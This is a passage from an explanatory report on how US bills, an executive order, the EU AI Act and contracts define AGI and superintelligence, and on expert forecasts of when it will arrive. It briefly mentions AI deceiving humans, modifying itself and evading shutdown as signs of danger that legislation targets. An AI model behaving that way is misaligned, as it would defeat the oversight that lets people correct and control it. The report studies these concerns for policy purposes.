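Exactly what counts as AGI hardly matters for much of the committee's work, and members face no criminal penalty for misjudging it. The committee has to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach AGI, so it can plan for very capable machines without deciding whether they qualify. It must also assess what adversaries are doing, plan defences against their AI, and work out how commanders could override a machine.

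But the committee must also analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, over several time horizons. Congress has in effect asked the Pentagon for an AGI timeline without specifying what would count as AGI. Officers who use the definition in S. 2604 would probably forecast an earlier date than those who use IBM's. Congress will not be able to compare the committee's forecast with others unless the report states which definition it uses.

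The Deputy Secretary must send Congress that report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, although the deadline for creating it was 1 April. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so this is weak evidence that it didn't exist. They were more worried that Congress had provided no staff or budget, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before reporting, because it is required to meet just once every three months.

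### Hawley and Blumenthal: a definition to study

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of the characteristics" on a list. The list includes working autonomously for long periods, being able to alter itself in ways that could escape human control, and what Congress Docket paraphrases as "superhuman cognitive performance".

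The word "all" narrows the definition. A model that surpassed every living mathematician but stopped after each answer would not meet it. The phrase "can easily be modified" widens it, because a developer can often make such a model work for days by changing the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that software can affect a model's performance.

The bill's main duties would apply to any "advanced" system, whether or not it meets the definition of superintelligence. A system counts as advanced if it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, unless Congress approves a different definition from the Secretary of Energy. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a sympathetic account, explains that developers would have to give information about these systems to a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before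 deploying them. The bill leaves the harder question of superintelligence for later study, and the programme's findings would contribute to recommendations for Congress.

### Sanders and Casar: a definition to enforce

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States. In November, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate bill (S. 5493) and the House bill (H.R. 10538) were both in committee.

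Accounts of the ban differ over whether a machine would have to match people or surpass them, because the sponsors changed the wording. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quoted "match or exceed" correctly on 16 September, a week before the bill existed.

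The introduced bill has a stricter test, under which a system must surpass people, not merely match them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the bill text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' announcement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the words "exceeds" and "across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill first, also used "exceeds" in its story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

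The change from "a broad range" to "most" may matter more than the change of verb. Two-fifths of all tasks could count as a broad range but not as most, whereas a machine that keeps improving at a task will soon go from matching the average adult to beating that adult. Neither wording specifies which people the machine has to beat, and beating the best specialists may take years longer than beating the average adult.

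Neither wording requires the machine to exceed people "greatly", as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does, so a system slightly better than ordinary adults at 51% of tasks would be illegal. The bill's name refers to superintelligence, but its test is closer to what most researchers call AGI.

A machine would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors take to include overthrowing the federal government. This part of the definition doesn't compare the machine with people, so it could cover a system that is superb at designing viruses but poor at everything else. It describes the danger that worries the sponsors much better than the comparison with people does. But no examiner can fully test for this ability, so a court would have to infer from lesser abilities whether a machine has it.

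The bill lists some of those abilities as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar described a ban on systems that display them, but the section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If deceiving humans is enough for a ban, the clause would cover old models that nobody considers superintelligent, such as GPT-4.5, which convinced most judges that it was a person in early 2025.

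### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do today

The bill's temporary pause is much easier to apply than its permanent ban. The pause would immediately stop work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

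People who violated or tried to get around the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", the announcement's term, which usually means dissolving the firm.

Any frontier laboratory would have to stop the relevant work at once. It is less clear whether the permanent ban would also apply to a system such as Astra. On the day the sponsors published their "match or exceed" summary, OpenAI released Astra and Greg Brockman claimed that it could qualify as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. A prosecutor could have cited his claim to argue that the summary's wording covered Astra.

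The stricter wording gives OpenAI a better defence, unless Brockman meant AGI as the company's charter defines it, because the charter also requires a system to outperform people. Claiming to have built such a system comes close to admitting to what the bill forbids.

A court would still have to choose the domains. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two of the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, so its makers would have been safe under that list. A prosecutor who chose examination subjects and programming contests instead might have won a case against them. The new department could publish an official list, but developers would train their models for the tests on it, and the tests would not stay difficult for long.

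### When the government calls all AI "super intelligence"

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made the vocabulary harder to follow. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

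According to the order, today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field, and they do more than imitate people. This argument has some merit, since Astra helped prove a new result about prime numbers. Trump himself made a simpler argument, telling the United Nations in September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

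The order, however, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. This definition doesn't require exceptional ability, and a spam filter can meet it. Before the signing, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

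The order and the Sanders-Casar bill do not conflict legally, because the bill has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence" and the order applies only where no law provides otherwise. But the terms could confuse the public. On the day of the order, the White House launched America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about public services, and described it with the new term. A pensioner who asks the portal about Medicare and then hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably conclude that the bill would shut the portal down. It would do so only if one of those models passed the bill's test, although the bill's pause could stop Google and xAI from training successors.

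The Pentagon's report in January may have a similar problem. Congress asked for findings on AGI, but because the report is a non-statutory document, the order appears to require the Pentagon to call existing AI "Super Intelligence" in it. The Pentagon would then have to explain when the military expects to move from "Super Intelligence" to artificial general intelligence, even though superintelligence usually means the more advanced of the two.

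Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, concludes that the order changes very little for now. The order amends no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump has gone further in public posts. He wrote on 8 October that the White House regards people who use the old term as "THE ENEMY", and on 28 November that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes the November post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).

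The order gives the SEC no power to do that. If the commission used its own authority over what companies tell investors, a firm that sells invoice-sorting software might have to describe its product as super intelligence, even though part of the commission's job is to stop companies from exaggerating.

The order's most important provision may be its request for a new definition. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities the order praises. Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that doing so could alter which products fall under every law that relies on it. If Congress limited the term to systems that do more than imitate people, a simple program that scores loan applications might escape rules that apply to it now.

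### Counting operations instead

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not compare machines with people. It defines general-purpose AI by breadth alone and applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and nobody has to decide what an average adult can do.

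The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model trained with fewer operations if it considers the model just as capable. The act doesn't limit how intelligent a model can be, but developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

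A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can work out its position before training begins. For ordinary language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25. Hardly anyone would call this model AGI, yet it is well above the European threshold and the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, though below the 10^26 in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

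Training a model with 10^25 operations is no longer especially expensive. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip sustains a reasonable 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, 10,000 of them would need about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost around $14 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

The number also becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Epoch estimated that the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by roughly a factor of three each year for earlier language models. If that rate holds, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss systems as capable as the ones it was meant for, while still covering mediocre models that their developers trained inefficiently.

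A regulator who looked only at training compute would also miss improvements made after training. For example, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, with no new training.

Some lawmakers also consider the developer's size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The audits a developer faces under that version depend on its revenue and resources, according to WLRN. Including resources makes sense because a developer can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything.

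The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That phrase is vague too, but officials judge imminent danger in other fields, and they could do so here without first deciding how the machine compares with people. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, without officials having to judge whether danger is imminent.

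### The clause that OpenAI and Microsoft gave up

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's charter, so Microsoft's rights depended on a decision that OpenAI might profit from making early.

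The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed the year before to treat AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that figure, but it measures commercial success rather than capability, so a popular chatbot might eventually qualify while a superintelligence that never left the laboratory would not.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one. The companies did not name the panel's members or describe a test for AGI.

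OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman's claim in September that Astra was AGI had no effect on those payments.

Two companies with excellent lawyers tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel, then settled on dates. Dates work well for dividing money but are much less useful for a safety law, because a dangerous system could arrive years before or after the date Congress picked.

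### Abilities or measurable substitutes?

The table includes California's law and gives the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 (US law) | None; mentions AGI without defining it | The Pentagon's committee | A report by 31 January 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (US bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer counts; Energy Department evaluates | Disclosure before deployment |
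| Sanders-Casar ban (US bill) | Exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | New department and the courts | Permanent ban; up to 20 years in prison |
| Sanders-Casar pause (US bill) | 10^25 operations or more | Developer counts; new department enforces | Work stops until rules exist, then charters |
| Order 14434 (US order) | Any AI under the existing statute | Federal agencies | Agencies change their vocabulary |
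| AI Act (EU law) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developer notifies; Commission can designate | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, fines |
| California's act (state law) | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue for some duties | Developer counts; state enforces | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Revenue and resources; imminent catastrophic risk | Auditors; Secretary of Commerce | Audits; possible suspension |
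| OpenAI-Microsoft contract | Formerly AGI; now dates | Formerly a board, then a panel | Payments through 2030, licence through 2032 |

The best argument for defining superintelligence by what it can do is that people fear its abilities. A developer can stay just below a compute threshold and still build something dangerous. Lawmakers also often use imprecise standards. Drivers, for example, must take "reasonable care", and courts have worked out what that means case by case.

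That method works badly for superintelligence. Courts worked out what reasonable care means from thousands of accidents, most of them survivable, but the sponsors of a ban want to prevent the first accident. A developer may also learn only after building a system that it exceeds people in most domains, and by then the developer has already committed the offence. And American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, which is a serious risk for a bill with a 20-year sentence.

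Compute is a poor measure of intelligence, but it is useful for deciding whose systems to examine. Examiners can then test for particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading shutdown, and the law can base penalties on the results. The EU and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill come closest to this arrangement. The Sanders-Casar bill could come closer if its new department turned the precursor characteristics into specific tests, and if those tests, rather than a general comparison with people, determined who had broken the law.

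The sponsors will have a chance to revise it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that any of these bills Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and that Democrats will then control both chambers.

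## When do experts expect it?

The Pentagon's committee must give Congress a forecast of the path to AGI by 31 January, and it can draw on many published ones. Their middle estimates run from 2027 to 2116, but they refer to different events. In November 2026 a small research group concluded that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. In a large 2023 survey, researchers' middle estimate was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for a closely related question. An expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century.

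### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish AI research. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them.

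This is a very high bar, as thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*. "Every task" includes physical work, and a machine that performed surgery perfectly but cost twice as much as a surgeon would not meet it. The definition in OpenAI's charter sets a much lower bar, because it covers only "most economically valuable work".

On average, the 1,714 people who answered this question gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts calculated these figures by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers to get a probability for every year, and then averaging the curves, rather than taking the median answer. This method affects the early years most. For example, if one respondent in ten were certain of arrival by 2027 and the rest thought it impossible, the average for 2027 would still be 10%.

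Earlier waves of the survey gave later dates. The aggregate forecast was 2061 in 2016, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059, which a later analysis put at 2060. The forecast hardly moved in those six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between is the obvious explanation, but a change in who was surveyed may also account for part of the shift. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two previously.

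AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. The answer was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the question asked when machines could do the jobs, not when employers would let them. Because occupations are made of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, presumably because "all occupations" brings different obstacles to mind than "every task". Sarma and colleagues also note that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

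People who publish at AI conferences know a lot about building AI but have no special training in predicting dates. The 2047 figure is good evidence of what the field believed in 2023, a year before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length.

People who argue against short timelines often cite a second survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for a study of the field's future. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

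The 76% rejected a method, and the question did not mention a year, so a researcher could agree with them and still expect AGI in 2032 from some new technique. The result is still evidence against the earliest dates, because a new technique has to be invented before anyone can scale it up. The strength of that evidence depends on what "current approaches" meant to people answering by early 2025. Some may have had in mind only larger models trained on more text, while others may have included training models to reason, which has driven much of the progress since.

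In the same survey, 77% said they would prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over "the direct pursuit of AGI". This is a preference rather than a forecast, and someone who expected AGI next year might hold it especially strongly.

### An expert panel and its median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). The panel answered the questions in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

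The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

A newspaper could easily report that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. They don't. The 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century, and those make up 80% of the total:

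0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel's figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The published medians don't determine that year. If the conditional probability rose evenly from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100, it would reach 62.5% in about 2062. If more of that increase came in the 2050s, as seems likely, the median would fall between 2050 and 2062.

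Multiplying the two numbers can also mislead, because each is a group median and they may come from different people. In an invented example with three experts, the first gives AGI a 95% chance of coming this century and, if it does, an 80% chance of coming by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%, and the third 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives chances of 76%, 16% and 25% for AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 25%.

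If the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, one person would give both middle answers and the result would be exactly 40%. The two rankings are plausibly similar, because people who expect AGI early also tend to be confident that it will come. So 40% is a sensible estimate, but the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers together to get the real figure.

### Metaculus

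Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build a record of accuracy. It has two long-running questions about AGI, and both define AGI as a single system that can pass a list of tests.

Metaculus collects forecasts for two milestones. To count as "weakly general AI", a system has to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of August 2028 for this milestone, from about 1,800 forecasters. To count as the "first general AI system", a system has to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot that assembles a model car. The median forecast for this milestone was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

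According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on questions like these had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, including for the version that requires a robot.

With exact tests, forecasters don't have to argue about what AGI means, but the date they predict depends on odd details. The weaker question limits how many old exam papers the system may have seen in training, and a developer who trains on most of the internet may be unable to prove that its system meets the limit. The question could also stay open after a system could do a lawyer's whole job, because nobody had tested it on a video game from 1984.

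### How one group's forecast moved to 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and rapidly become superintelligent. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Other members of the team had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. One of them suggested there that the story be read as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

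The group forecasts three milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could do all white-collar work. The last is the closest to AGI, though it goes beyond most definitions of it.

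The forecast dates moved later for most of a year. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, recorded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that his median for the third milestone was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. In January 2026, the Romanian site HotNews.ro, citing a Guardian story, reported in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and now thought humanity had more time.

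The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

The large change came after 5 November, when METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

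Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. In August even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They tried several ways of projecting it forward:

- "Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. If AI's taste keeps improving in a straight line at the recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives between July and the end of 2027.
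- Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks that AI carries out at each level of independence. Extending that trend gives late 2027.
- AI company staff report how much faster AI makes them. Exponential growth in those reports gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model simulates many possible futures. The researchers kept those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and the median among them was February 2027.

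All the members who took part now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's median estimate for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030.

These forecasts are conditional too, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group wants companies and governments to slow it, and OpenAI now proposes doing so in some form. If development is slowed substantially, the forecast dates will be too early.

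The evidence is also thinner than the number of methods suggests. Several methods start from measurements of one company, so they agree partly because they share a starting point. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

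The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from keeping only the model's rare fast futures. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, either the world is in one of those futures or the model is wrong, and this method assumes the model is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors and found several possible ones, but they reached no firm conclusion.

Other people who take the same risks seriously have stopped short of the group's forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Absent a slowdown, he would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he was mainly puzzled that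 METR's report had surprised anyone, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Speaking in a personal capacity, Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes that timing as an outlier and reports that even most people in AI safety think such dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

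### What the laboratories' leaders expect

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, the earliest date given by any of the large companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. He has reasoned largely by extrapolation. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that in about three years models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and then towards a PhD, and that if the trend continued, powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

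In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He first had to make it precise enough to test, and he thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all. Early 2027 is only weeks away, so this will be one of the first major AGI forecasts that anyone can check.

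In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail completely. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and he gave no probability of reaching it. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI research "intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system, made of many cooperating agents, by 2028. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern milestone.

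Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities, which are more useful to planners. In May 2026 he put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported that he gave it about 30% by 2027. His median therefore falls in 2028, with a 40% chance that it takes until after 2028.

Altman, Pachocki and Clark all forecast the automation of AI research, which is narrower than AGI. A system could design its own successor and still be unable to run a clinic or a primary school. Their forecasts matter for AGI only if that successor, or one a few generations later, can also do the other work AGI requires, as Good argued in 1965.

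### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and neither runs an AI company. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of AI, reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that both expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". That phrase gives only the early end of a range. Hinton has publicly estimated five to 20 years, without much confidence, so "five years" alone misstates his prediction.

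Both joined other researchers in a September 2026 paper on whether automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The closest the paper comes to a date is again a forecast about research. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some extrapolations, which the researchers called tentative, suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Alexandr Wang and the Riemann hypothesis

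On 21 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. The next day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on X arguing that superintelligence is arriving.

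Wang's argument begins in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did extremely well on a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. He wrote that the competition's problems demanded more intelligence than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. Models still couldn't do that work because they lacked context and practical knowledge. Over the next two years, developers supplied much of that context and knowledge, and models became good at coding and cybersecurity.

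Wang expects the same to happen on a larger scale. He argues that if a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it has more raw intelligence than almost any field requires. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his list of what remains: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also argues that AI research is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it and improve themselves (reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Wang gave no year for superintelligence, though he wrote that what people do over the next year will have great consequences.

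In a follow-up quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and endorsed his employer Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers instead of for self-improvement.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks solid so far. Raj reported on 23 November that mathematicians were still examining it. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In *AI #196*, thezvi regards the hypothesis as proved and reports that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches what Riemann proposed and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions, but this is far easier than checking the whole argument by hand. The Clay Mathematics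 Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, will not give its verdict until at least two years after publication.

Even with a correct proof, Wang's conclusion also assumes that intellectual difficulty is a single scale, so that whoever can do the hardest task can do every easier one. Machines have not behaved that way. Nearly two years after o3's success, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, which are surely easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Wang could reply that Astra lacked know-how, but acquiring know-how and running experiments may take most of the time. A brilliant drug designer, for example, has to wait years to learn whether patients live longer.

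His argument is stronger for AI research itself, where experiments run on computers, many finish within days, and the results are numbers. If the argument holds for any field outside mathematics, it should hold for AI research first.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on the same day as Wang that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He used the White House's two-word spelling, but he presumably meant more than ordinary AI, because he added "Welcome to the Singularity". The term refers to the point at which machines improve too fast for people to predict what follows.

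### The slower side

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with both. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model of that world to predict the effects of its actions. By watching and touching things, a young child learns that an unsupported cup will fall. LeCun, like the AAAI majority, is rejecting one method of reaching human-level AI. He is working on an alternative, and if it succeeded, human-level AI might come fairly soon.

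Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel titled *AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI agents could not yet do the job of an employee or an intern, partly because they don't keep learning from what people tell them. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability on Hendrycks's scale. Karpathy thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and based his estimate on his experience with earlier ones. Many people took it as pessimistic, though it is earlier than the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2047.

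In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for economic reasons. Much recent progress has come from using far more computation to train models to reason and to let them think longer before they answer. A company can multiply a small computing budget by a hundred quite quickly, but can't do so again once that budget is among its largest costs. Ord's argument is about the next few years and is compatible with many dates for AGI. It also points in the opposite direction from METR's estimate for Anthropic, so data from 2027 should support one over the other.

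Marcus has not offered a better estimate than the 50 years he gave the Senate. He dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, and he still doubts that models can handle open-ended work. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, shares part of that concern. He told the Guardian in January that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change. His point about inertia concerns the effects of AGI, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI in 2028.

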